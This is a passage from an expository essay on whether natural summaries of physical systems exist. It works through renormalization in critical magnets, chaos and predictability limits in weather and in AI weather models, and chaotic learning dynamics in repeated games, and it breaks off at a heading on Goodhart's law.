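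In a single row of Ising spins where neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, spins two apart have a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81. Deleting every other spin therefore leaves another Ising row, whose neighbours have a correlation of 0.81. Repeating this step gives 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03, so the spins soon look almost independent. Only a row with zero or perfect correlation stays the same under this step, which is why a single row has no critical point above zero temperature.

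On a square grid, deleting spins creates new interactions, for example between diagonal neighbours, so physicists have to follow many parameters at once. The correlation length ξ is easier to follow. A step that halves all distances also halves ξ, measured in sites. If ξ starts at 10, it falls to 5, then 2.5, and the magnet soon looks very hot. In a critical magnet ξ is infinite and stays infinite, and repeated steps bring the magnet towards a fixed point, a set of parameters that a further step leaves unchanged.

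Near the fixed point, some combinations of parameter changes grow with each step, and physicists call these relevant. Others shrink and are called irrelevant. The Ising critical point has two relevant combinations, the distance from the critical temperature and the external magnetic field. In two dimensions, each step that halves the resolution doubles the first and multiplies the second by about 3.7. After ten such steps, a difference from the critical temperature of one part in a million grows to about one part in a thousand, while the effects of irrelevant details mostly disappear.

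Renormalization can also describe ordinary averaging. Jona-Lasinio treats adding two independent copies of a quantity and dividing by √2 as a renormalization step whose fixed point is the bell curve. Each step multiplies a small lopsidedness in the distribution by 0.71 and a small excess in its tails by 0.5. Because these details shrink with each step, they are irrelevant in the central limit theorem in the same sense that some details are irrelevant in the critical magnet, though the magnet has a different fixed point.

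Systems that approach the same fixed point behave alike at large scales, whatever they are made of, a property called universality. Magnets, fluids at the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable, and certain pairs of liquids about to separate share critical exponents, such as the 1/4 in r^(−1/4), if they have the same number of dimensions and the same symmetries. The exponents in three dimensions differ from those on a flat grid, but they are also the same for all these materials.

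### Which parameters survive

In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Machta, Chachra and colleagues examined how much an observer of a coarse-grained system can learn about its microscopic parameters. They gave an Ising model 13 parameters, one for the external field and the others for the strength of interactions between near and slightly more distant neighbours. They simulated a 64 by 64 grid at its critical point. At first the observer sees every spin. Each coarse-graining step hides half of the visible sites in a checkerboard pattern, without changing the underlying system.

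Machta and colleagues used the Fisher information matrix to measure what the observer can learn. The matrix describes how much a small change in the parameters alters the probabilities of what the observer sees. Each eigenvalue corresponds to one combination of parameters. If an eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller than another, the observer needs a hundred times as much data to estimate its combination equally precisely.

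The two largest eigenvalues, which correspond to temperature and field, barely shrank as sites disappeared, while the other eleven kept falling. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) predicts that each step divides each of these eleven eigenvalues by 2, 4 or 8, depending on the parameter combination. Temperature and field remain measurable because they control the size of the large patches and the overall balance of up and down, which are visible even when most spins are hidden. The other combinations affect only fine details.

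Machta and colleagues call a model sloppy if its predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the rest. In one of their examples, a particle hops along a line, and seven parameters set the chances of jumps of different lengths. After one jump, an observer can measure all seven equally well. After many jumps, the observations depend mainly on the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their average drift and their spread. Models of cell biology and other complicated systems show a similar pattern of sensitivity, even where there is no clear gap in scale and nobody can derive the simpler model by renormalization.

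A result by Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, concerns the state of a magnet instead of its parameters. Take a block V, surround it with a buffer that the observer ignores, and call everything beyond the buffer the environment E. The task is to compress V into a summary H that keeps as much information about E as possible for its size. In symbols, the best compression minimizes

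I(V; H) − λ I(H; E),

where I is shared information and λ sets how much a bit about the environment is worth. When λ is small, the best summary is empty. As λ rises past a threshold, the summary begins to track one feature of the block. Gordon and colleagues proved that, for a wide buffer, this is the most relevant quantity in the renormalization group's sense. In the critical Ising model, it is the magnetization, the balance of up and down spins. They confirmed the prediction numerically on a very small system, a cylinder only three sites around.

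This favors the natural abstraction hypothesis, because two observers who compress a critical block for the same purpose should both keep the magnetization before anything else. The magnetization can also be a very good summary of the block. On a large cylinder, with a buffer as long as the cylinder's circumference, the theory gives a correlation factor of about 0.46 for the magnetization and 0.002 for the next most relevant quantity, the local energy. With a much narrower buffer, finer features of the block matter too.

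But a natural latent needs redundancy as well as mediation, meaning that each part alone must be enough to work out the latent. The surroundings of a critical block give only a rough estimate of its magnetization. If the buffer grows in proportion to the blocks, neither the error in this estimate nor the error from treating the blocks as independent shrinks with size. So the magnetization can summarize the information one block gives about another without being recoverable from each of them.

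### Few parameters, but no short description of a state

Renormalization strongly supports the claim that a few parameters describe a critical system's ensemble, the full range of its possible states and their probabilities. People often confuse this with the claim that a few numbers at one scale describe the particular state the system is in, which is false at a critical point.

For a gas at equilibrium, the difference hardly matters. Its temperature and density fix the probabilities of all its states, and an observer who knows these two values also knows nearly everything about the gas's actual large-scale condition. But someone who knows the exact temperature of a critical magnet of 1,024 by 1,024 spins, and knows that there is no outside field, still has only an even chance of guessing whether most spins in the top left quarter point up.

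Measuring the average over the whole grid helps, but the averages of its quarters differ from it. By the L^(−1/8) rule, a quarter's average typically differs from that of the block containing it by about 43 per cent of the block's typical average. The same is true of the quarters of each quarter, and so on down until the blocks are only a few sites wide. Each level has four times as many blocks as the one above. In the warm magnet, an observer can stop at blocks much wider than ξ, because their averages are all close to zero, but the critical magnet has no natural block size at which to stop.

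Two minds that study many critical magnets should both discover the critical temperature and the exponents. Because of universality, they might agree on the exponents even if one studied magnets and the other fluids. But they might summarize a particular magnet differently. One might record averages over blocks of 50 sites while the other traces the outlines of the largest patches, and each would keep information that the other discarded.

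### When a phase change alters the summary

Wentworth and Lorell use the Ising model to show how a phase change affects natural latents. When neighbouring spins are only weakly linked, distant chunks of the magnet are nearly independent, so the natural latent is empty. When the links are strong, distant chunks are independent once the overall direction is known, and any large chunk reveals that direction. The phase change therefore affects which variable is the natural latent, as well as its value. They treat this as the defining feature of a phase change and suggest that the definition extends to other fields.

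A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post recalled noting, while reading a textbook on complex systems, that critical points might be where "previous abstractions you can usually use break down". This is compatible with Wentworth and Lorell's account, which describes the magnet on either side of the critical point. At the point itself, the empty latent ignores correlations that are still large, and the magnet's overall direction has not yet settled. The suggestion is right about summaries of a state, but it goes too far if it also covers the parameters and exponents, which are most useful at the critical point.

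*Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021) shows the summary changing in a less familiar system. In the model, short rods called dimers lie along the edges of a square grid so that every site touches exactly one rod. Gökmen and colleagues trained neural networks to compress a block of the grid into two binary digits while keeping as much information as possible about its distant surroundings. They repeated this at many temperatures without specifying which features the networks should keep.

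At low temperatures, the rods line up in one of four patterns. The networks learned to identify the pattern, which takes exactly two bits, and this information did not fade with distance. It closely fits the definition of a natural latent. At high temperatures, the networks instead learned summaries that track imbalances in how the rods are arranged and behave mathematically like an electric field. Here the information shared with the surroundings fell as a power of distance.

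Criticality requires fine tuning in the Ising model, but not in the rods, which are critical at every temperature above the transition. One per cent above the Ising model's critical temperature, ξ has fallen to about 57 sites, and chunks much further apart than that are nearly independent. How often natural latents fail for this reason therefore depends on how many systems stay near a critical point without anyone adjusting them, as some physicists claim financial markets do.

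### Where renormalization gives no simple answer

Renormalization works in the Ising model because the parameters move steadily towards a few fixed points. Susan McKay, Nihat Berker and Scott Kirkpatrick reported in 1982 that in certain models of spin glasses, which are magnets with conflicting interactions, the parameters instead wander chaotically from one renormalization step to the next. Two materials with almost identical interactions between neighbouring atoms can then have very different effective interactions between large blocks. By studying the overall pattern of the wandering, physicists can still describe the range of likely interactions, even when they can't predict the value at a given scale.

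Watson, Onorati and Cubitt (2021) found a more extreme case in *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows*. They studied a quantum material, designed on paper in earlier work, whose interactions encode a computer program. Repeated renormalization takes the material to one of two fixed points, which correspond to different phases. Which fixed point it reaches depends on whether the program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can determine this for every program.

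Each renormalization step is easy to compute, and as the steps continue, the parameters reflect a longer stretch of the program's run. Two versions of the material can stay arbitrarily close for an enormous number of steps, then abruptly separate when one of the programs stops. In a chaotic flow, knowing the starting parameters more precisely allows a longer forecast, but here even exact knowledge of them is not enough to predict whether the two versions will separate.

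Watson and colleagues call their material "highly artificial". Each of its sites has an enormous number of possible states, and its interaction strengths depend on a number that encodes the program and on that number's length in binary. They consider both features unlikely in nature. They also used prior knowledge of the material's lowest-energy states to design the renormalization step. Their result shows that coarse-graining cannot be guaranteed to reveal every system's large-scale behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect this problem in ordinary materials.

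Fracton models are less contrived. They are quantum models in which some disturbances cannot move freely, and they interfere with the assumption that fine detail stops mattering at large scales. Gorantla, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *The low-energy limit of some exotic lattice theories and UV/IR mixing*, analyse a closely related model in which every site of a square grid has an angle φ. The part of the energy that links different sites depends only on the combination

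φ(x+1, y+1) − φ(x+1, y) − φ(x, y+1) + φ(x, y)

around each small square. Adding the same amount to every angle in one row leaves this combination unchanged, and the same goes for columns. Neighbouring rows can therefore have completely unrelated angles at no cost in this energy. Renormalization normally discards jagged patterns first, because they take more energy than smooth ones, but in this model some of them take no more.

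As a result, the large-scale description depends on how the observer reaches it. On a grid L sites wide, the energies of some of the model's excitations shrink as 1/L, while those of others shrink as 1/L². If the observer makes the grid finer while holding its physical size and the energies of the 1/L² group fixed, the energies of the 1/L group grow without limit and those excitations drop out of the description. If the observer makes the grid infinitely large first, all these energies go to zero and both groups remain. Physicists call this sensitivity of large scales to small ones UV/IR mixing. *Generalized Modulated Symmetries in ℤ₂ Topological Ordered Phases* (2025) describes other models in which even the number of lowest-energy states depends on the number of sites in the grid.

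Physicists disagree about how serious a problem this is for renormalization. *Fractal Quantum Phase Transitions* (2021) describes a critical point where jagged patterns survive at low energy, and concludes that the standard method does not apply there. *Fractonic Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless transition from a renormalization group perspective* (2022) considers a proposed workaround, choosing what to discard according to the model's symmetries instead of always discarding the finest detail. This makes coarse-graining possible again in some fracton models, but an observer must know the symmetries to tell which details are safe to ignore.

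## Chaos: what is erased and what can still be predicted

At a critical point, too much detail stays relevant to fit in a small summary. Chaos has nearly the opposite effect, making most of what an observer knows about a system useless for predicting its distant future. Wentworth argues that this is one of the main reasons good summaries exist.

His example is a billiard table with no friction, on which the balls bounce without losing energy. A player shoots along a line of evenly spaced balls but gets the angle wrong by a small amount Δθ. If the balls have radius R and stand a distance L apart, the first ball is off course by about LΔθ when it reaches the second, so it strikes slightly off centre. The second ball then leaves at an angle that is wrong by roughly

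(L / 2R) · Δθ.

Each further collision multiplies the error by the same factor. For balls 5 centimetres wide and 50 centimetres apart, the factor is about 10, so an error of a millionth of a degree grows to several degrees in seven collisions, and soon afterwards a ball misses its neighbour.

### Lyapunov exponents and the predictability horizon

The Lyapunov exponent λ is the rate at which small differences between two states of a chaotic system grow. If the states start a distance δ₀ apart, then after a time t their distance is about

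δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt),

for as long as it stays small. To find out how long a forecast remains useful, set δ(t) equal to the largest error you can tolerate and solve for the time:

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / δ₀).

If the tolerance is about as large as the system's normal variation, T is the predictability horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than guessing the system's long-run average.

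If errors double every two days, λ is ln(2)/2, or about 0.35 per day, and measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by ln(10)/λ, or about 6.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days, so a millionfold improvement adds only about 40 days in total.

Growing errors do not always spoil a prediction. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of a thousand cells that double in number every hour, with an initial count accurate to 1 per cent. After ten hours, the error is 1,024 times larger, but so is the population, so the count is still accurate to 1 per cent. In contrast, a growing error in a billiard ball's direction soon covers the whole range of possible directions, because direction can only vary over 360 degrees.

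### What chaos leaves behind

Wentworth explains the loss of predictability in terms of digits. The player knows the first few digits of a ball's angle but not the later ones, and with each collision, later digits start to affect the visible motion. The collisions destroy no information, since someone who knew the exact final state could work out the exact starting state. But the player ends up knowing only about combinations of early and late digits. Similarly, someone who hears that two hidden coins match has learned something about the pair but nothing about either coin.

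Energy is an exception. Collisions conserve it, so a player who knows the total energy to within 1 per cent still knows it that accurately after a million collisions. The number of balls and the size of the table don't change either. These three quantities correspond to the energy, number of atoms and volume that summarize a settled gas. Other information can disappear very quickly. Sornette and Osorio (2010) note in *Prediction* that a molecule of air in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions.

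The argument works well for a gas that has had time to mix. But it concerns the far future and, like the Telephone Theorem, it doesn't determine how many quantities will survive until then. Wentworth thinks only observation can settle this. Some of what survives can be very detailed, such as a human genome, which has about three billion letters. Another commenter pointed out that noise doesn't wipe out genes, because living things copy them digitally.

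When a reader asked what a system without useful summaries would be like, Wentworth replied that it would conserve information at the large scale as well as the microscopic one, so everything an observer knew about it would stay relevant to every prediction. The game in which each player copies out a whole book is similarly extreme. Many systems fall between this extreme and the settled gas. They have lost some detail but not nearly all of it, and the argument from chaos does not describe their summaries.

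Weather a few days ahead is one example. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) used a small version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, which starts each forecast from two snapshots of the atmosphere, each containing about five million numbers. Some of this information stops being useful for prediction much sooner than the rest. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) reports that a tiny disturbance can completely rearrange the clouds within 6 to 12 hours but takes about two weeks to affect the largest wind patterns. Someone forecasting three days ahead should therefore track cyclones but ignore individual clouds, and someone forecasting ten years ahead should ignore both. Two minds predicting over different periods may need different summaries of the same atmosphere.

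### Flows with many scales

The formula for T assumes that λ stays the same however small the error is. This holds in the three-variable model of chaos that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that the butterfly effect Lorenz later described is a more severe problem, which Lorenz had analysed in a 1969 paper. Lorenz proposed that in some fluids with motion at many scales, two nearly identical states become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time, and that making the initial difference smaller does not lengthen that time.

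The reason is that small motions change faster than large ones. Palmer imagines a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast cyclones seven days ahead. Its errors come from motions too small for the boxes to capture. Halving the boxes captures some of these motions, but errors in them grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the smaller boxes add only three and a half days to the forecast. Halving the boxes again adds 1.75 days, and so on:

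7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Such a sum stays finite only if its terms shrink quickly enough. In three-dimensional turbulence, the time an eddy takes to turn over is roughly proportional to its width to the power 2/3. An eddy half as wide turns over in 0.63 of the time, and 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + … adds up to 2.7. So an error that starts in arbitrarily small eddies can still reach the largest ones within a few of the largest eddies' turnover times. In the formula, λ rises as the error shrinks, which cancels the benefit of greater precision. In some other flows, eddies of all sizes turn over in about the same time, so the sum grows without limit and greater precision always helps.

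The atmosphere's large motions are closer to those other flows, while its small ones are closer to three-dimensional turbulence. Selz and Craig put the change at a scale of about 400 kilometres. Lorenz's calculation was cruder. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to it is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasized results for an energy distribution like that of the small motions. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory also does not describe how fast predictability decays. Vonich and Hakim trace the popular figure of two weeks to a 1966 study in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days.

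Present forecasts are still some way short of this limit. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that fast-growing small-scale errors dominate only when the initial errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Durran and Gingrich (2014), who examined simulations of two winter storms, also suggest that large-scale errors may often be the main limit on regional forecasts.

In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) asked whether random molecular motion is enough to make a large flow unpredictable. In their equations for the air near the ground, this noise has a strength of only about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Since no computer can simulate such turbulent air in full, they used a simplified model with one variable for each scale of motion, each scale half the size of the one before. They ran it many times from the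 same starting state, changing only the noise.

The runs separated first at the smallest scales, and the differences then spread to larger ones. Eddies wider than about 10 centimetres became random after 3.4 of their own turnover times, regardless of how strong the noise was. For air near the ground, that is about two seconds for an eddy 10 centimetres wide and 17 minutes for one a kilometre wide.

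Physicists call this spontaneous stochasticity. The outcome remains random even in the limit where the noise vanishes and the flow becomes infinitely turbulent. *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026) explains that the weaker noise in this limit acts on smaller and faster scales, which amplify it more quickly. Bandak and colleagues also found that different types of noise led to the same probabilities at larger scales, so the statistics of the flow were predictable even though no single run was. *Beyond chaos* (Eyink and Goldenfeld, 2025) compares this to universality at critical points.

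It is less certain that real fluids behave this way. Eyink and Goldenfeld report strong evidence from detailed simulations for a related effect, in which the distance between particles carried by turbulence stops depending on how close together they started. Laboratory experiments have been inconclusive, and at the time of their review nobody had derived the effect from the standard equations of fluid motion.

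### Weather and climate

We can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next July, but we can easily estimate how often it rains there in July. Climate is the set of long-run probabilities of different kinds of weather. It depends on things like sunlight, geography and greenhouse gases, and hardly at all on where today's storms are. As with the critical magnet, a fairly small set of parameters can describe the range of possible states without specifying the current one.

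Wentworth's argument needs a change for the atmosphere, which has no fixed energy that forecasters could measure once and rely on, because it constantly gains energy from sunlight and radiates it into space. Its long-run summary consists mostly of outside conditions, along with the state of slower parts of the system, such as the oceans.

For periods between a few days and a season ahead, forecasters run many forecasts, typically 50, from slightly different starting states and use them to estimate probabilities. Palmer notes that these ensembles also show how predictable the weather currently is. If the forecasts stay close together, the weather can be predicted further ahead than usual.

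### What AI weather models learn about chaos

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather. Most predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, then use that prediction as the input for the next step. On many common measures, they are more accurate than the best physics-based models for forecasts up to ten days ahead. This accuracy might suggest that they have learned how the atmosphere behaves, including how forecast errors grow.

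Selz and Craig tested this with six AI models and ICON, a physics-based model. They ran each one five times from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the uncertainty in current measurements. In the most detailed version of ICON, their measure of the difference between the forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. The AI models Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no such burst. GraphCast and three others showed faster early growth, but it came from numerical noise, not from storms. In two of these four, it disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the models on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

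Selz and Craig then varied the initial error by a factor of a thousand. As the error shrank, the horizon in ICON levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, each tenfold reduction in error added the same amount of time to the horizon, which would make the atmosphere predictable indefinitely. GraphCast levelled off at 15 or 17 days, depending on the type of processor.

Newer models produce a range of possible forecasts instead of a single one. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four of these models, using 50 forecasts from each. In all four, uncertainty moved to larger scales over five days, as it should. At a scale of 400 kilometres, only one model started with little enough uncertainty to test for rapid growth, and its uncertainty did not grow rapidly. The forecasts in this study and in Selz and Craig's main experiment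 started on 26 June 2021, a day chosen for its strong storms over North America.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the missing growth to coarse-graining in the training data. The study used a simple system devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables that stand for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones that stand for small-scale motion. Networks of identical design were trained on data that left out different amounts of detail. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than one trained on the full data, but the more accurate network's Lyapunov exponent was about eight times too small. The network trained on the full data had roughly the right exponent and showed rapid error growth.

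The network with more information did worse because its small errors in the fast variables soon spoiled its forecast of the slow ones. The other network had learned only the average effect of the fast variables.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in the four official versions of Pangu-Weather. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days, though its errors grew more realistically. Some of this loss may instead come from the one-hour version reusing its own output 24 times as often.

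They also trained a network to predict past weather from present weather. The network stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the matching forecast model. A physics-based model run backwards would fail almost immediately, because friction and other processes that smooth out small differences would amplify them instead.

Selz and Craig suspected that errors in the reconstructed weather data had prevented AI models from learning the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same failure with simulated data that had no such errors, which makes coarse-graining the better explanation. The results partly support the natural abstraction hypothesis, because large-scale variables can be predicted days ahead without using the small-scale ones. But a model built on large-scale variables can forecast well and still give a badly wrong estimate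 of how far ahead accurate forecasts are possible. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest representing the missing small-scale motions as memory and noise, as in the equations of Zwanzig and Mori.

One result from an AI model seems to contradict the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim took 732 starting times from 2020 and repeatedly adjusted GraphCast's starting state to make its forecast match what had happened. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the forecasts to 32 days of weather. These forecasts remained skilful by a common standard for 27.5 days, and some improvement was detectable until day 33.

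Real forecasters cannot do this, because they don't know the future weather. The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 per cent, on day four. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved its forecasts by a similar amount. When they instead accepted changes to the starting state only if these helped both models, the gap between the models' average improvements fell from 64 to 10 per cent.

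From some starting states, GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month. This is weak evidence about the atmosphere's own limit of predictability, because GraphCast does not reproduce the error growth that is thought to cause that limit. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question.

### Learning the statistics of a chaotic system

Beyond the prediction horizon, a model can still get a system's statistics right, but training it to make accurate forecasts does not ensure this. When the state can't be predicted, the forecast with the lowest average squared error is the long-run average. A model that learns this forecast will predict a constant value even though the system keeps fluctuating.

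Researchers have tried to avoid this in foundation models for time series, which train on many systems so that they can handle new ones without further training. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025) introduced one called DynaMix, trained mainly on artificial chaotic systems with three variables. Given a stretch of data from an unfamiliar system, DynaMix accurately reproduced the system's long-term statistics. Its short-term forecasts were often better than those of other foundation models, even on kinds of real-world data that those models had trained on and DynaMix had not. It had serious difficulty when a system's statistics changed over time or when its parts moved at widely different speeds, as those of the atmosphere do. *Zero-Shot Long-Term Forecasting in Foundation Models for Non-Autonomous Dynamical Systems* (2026) addresses systems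 whose rules change with time.

Another model, *ChaosNexus* (2025), was trained with an extra penalty for predicting the wrong distribution of states. Its long forecasts kept the shape of the system's attractor, the set of states the system visits in the long run. A model designed for single systems, trained on the same data, failed to reproduce Lorenz's 1963 system.

A model that correctly predicts the statistics of a new system may have inferred something like the system's parameters. But we can't confirm this from its forecasts alone, just as Bob's matching predictions couldn't show that he shared Alice's concept of bias.

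A few studies have looked inside AI weather models, mostly using sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, report finding physical features that people can interpret. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) compared 3,589 features and singled out four for closer study. A model might plausibly represent cyclones, since they last for days while the clouds inside them come and go. But *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) questions whether weather features combine by addition, as standard sparse autoencoders assume, and proposes a nonlinear alternative.

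Finding a cyclone feature in a model shows that the model can form a concept people also have. It is weaker evidence that the model formed the concept only because of how the world is, because people had already chosen which variables to record, how finely and how often. Most of these models also learned from the same reconstruction of past weather, so they would probably have some features in common even if other descriptions of the atmosphere worked equally well.

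## Adversaries: opponents who exploit the summary

An opponent in a game has a reason to stop doing whatever you have learned to expect, whereas the weather doesn't change because you forecast it. A simple example is matching pennies. Two players, the matcher and the hider, each secretly choose heads or tails, then show their coins at the same time. The matcher wins a penny from the hider if the coins match and loses a penny to the hider if they differ.

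Suppose the hider shows heads 60 per cent of the time. A matcher who notices can show heads every round and gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 pennies a round on average. The hider can prevent this by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability. The matcher can be exploited too, since one who always shows heads will lose a penny a round once the hider switches to tails. When both players choose at random with equal probability, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

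"Usually heads" was a useful summary of the hider, but it no longer holds under good play. At equilibrium, past moves give no information about the next one. An observer can still predict each player's mixed strategy (the probability of choosing each move) and the value of the game (the average gain per round when both sides play well), which here is zero.

Both follow from the payoffs. If the matcher wins two pennies instead of one for matching heads, the hider should show heads only 40 per cent of the time. The matcher then gains an average of 0.2 pennies a round by playing either heads (2 × 0.4 − 0.6) or tails (0.6 − 0.4). This bias towards tails can last indefinitely because the matcher cannot exploit it.

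Real players often leave patterns that an opponent could use. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* notes that people are poor at generating random behaviour. Groups can show patterns too. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had people play many rounds against randomly assigned partners, and the group's mix of moves kept cycling.

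### Learners who never settle

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, showed that even idealized learners may never reach equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. Each of their simulated players gradually shifts towards moves that have been doing well. If xᵢ is how often a player uses move i, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (payoff of move i − the player's average payoff),

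with payoffs calculated against the opponent's current mix.

This kind of learning conserves the product of all six frequencies, three for each player. The product's growth rate is the sum of the six brackets. That sum is always zero, because the payoffs of rock, paper and scissors against any mix add up to zero, and the two players' averages cancel since one player's gain is the other's loss. At equilibrium every frequency is 1/3, so the product is 1/729, its largest possible value. At one of Sato and colleagues' starting points it is about 18 times smaller, so players who start there can never reach equilibrium. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes this geometrically, with each path staying at a constant distance from the equilibrium by a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

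In the ordinary game, the players' strategies follow regular orbits. Sato and colleagues then made one player give the other a bonus for every tie. The product is still conserved, but with a bonus of half a point, four of the five starting conditions they list led to chaos. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance which kind an arbitrary start will produce. The average payoff over a long period still equals the equilibrium payoff, though payoffs in individual rounds can differ from it a lot.

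Sato and colleagues also argued that clever players would not keep learning in a regular pattern, because an opponent could extrapolate it and exploit them. They conjectured that sufficiently sophisticated learners end up either at equilibrium or in chaos. If so, the risk of being exploited removes patterns from how players learn as well as from their moves in matching pennies.

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) asked how common this is in larger games. They generated two-player games with 50 moves per player and random payoffs, then simulated players who learn from experience and gradually forget it. Some pairs settled on fixed strategies, some cycled, and others played chaotically. The most complex chaos occurred when the players' interests were moderately opposed and they forgot very little. It involved so many independent variables that no realistic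 amount of data would let a player predict the other's moves. Galla and Farmer conjectured that some games are unlearnable by any method.

Players settled most readily when one's gain was nearly the other's loss and both forgot quickly. But settling in this model doesn't necessarily mean reaching a Nash equilibrium. At a fixed point, the probability of move i is proportional to

exp( (β/α) · average payoff of move i ),

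where α is the rate of forgetting and β is how strongly players respond to past success. If α is much larger than β, the players settle on nearly random play because they hardly respond to payoffs at all.

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that the range of conditions under which learning converges shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

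In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) looked for a cause of failure to converge that does not depend on one learning rule. In many games, players who keep choosing the best reply to each other's last move end up in a loop. With ten moves each and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, only 2.7 per cent of random games had no such loop. The loops predicted fairly well how often six learning rules failed to converge. Pangallo and colleagues caution that designed games, such as auctions and road networks, might not resemble random ones, and they leave open whether real games have fewer loops.

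### When learning does converge

Some mathematicians have tried to prove that no learning rule always reaches equilibrium. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) describes an early result by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, who showed in 2003 that when players don't know each other's payoffs, no learning rule can converge to every Nash equilibrium in a way that withstands small disturbances.

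*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) identifies an obstacle to reaching equilibrium that remains even if players know all the payoffs. It applies to rules that use no randomness or memory and in which a small change in the players' current strategies never causes a jump in the next ones. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, the equilibria form a closed six-sided loop. A rule that leaves every point on the loop in place can't also draw all other strategies steadily towards the loop, for much the same reason that you can't pull a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it.

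This theorem is narrow in scope. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that the game depends on numerical coincidences that almost no game has. The theorem also rules out only a strict form of convergence, to the whole set of equilibria. A rule that moves the players straight toward one chosen equilibrium works in every game. However, the players would need to know where that equilibrium is before they start, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method can find one in every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule guaranteed to converge requires a similarly impractical calculation at each step.

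Milionis and colleagues also proved that when small changes to their game's payoffs remove the coincidences, it is still impossible to converge, in their strict sense, even to approximate equilibria. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loop in a game where each player sets three numbers between 0 and 1. Its theorem concerns points where small adjustments bring no first-order gain, and does not cover random rules, rules that jump, or rules that aim for a single equilibrium.

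Some learning rules provably converge in three important classes of games: potential games, in which one shared quantity tracks what each player gains by changing strategy; two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss; and two-player games in which one player has only two moves.

Sato and colleagues' game is zero-sum, yet play never settled, because many learning rules converge only on average. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) explains that with a large family of common rules, the players' average strategies approach equilibrium in zero-sum games even when their current strategies do not. Some newer rules make current play converge as well. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) give a general way to convert a rule that converges on average into one whose current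 play converges, for all two-player games with finitely many moves and some larger ones.

Averages can be predictable outside zero-sum games too. In *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026) studied a population choosing between two options that get worse as more people use them, such as two roads. A common learning rule can make the split chaotic. As with the climate, the next state is then hard to predict, but they showed how to calculate long-run averages of quantities such as payoffs and total cost. These averages may depend on where the system starts, because some versions of the game have more than one long-run pattern.

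### Goodhart's law

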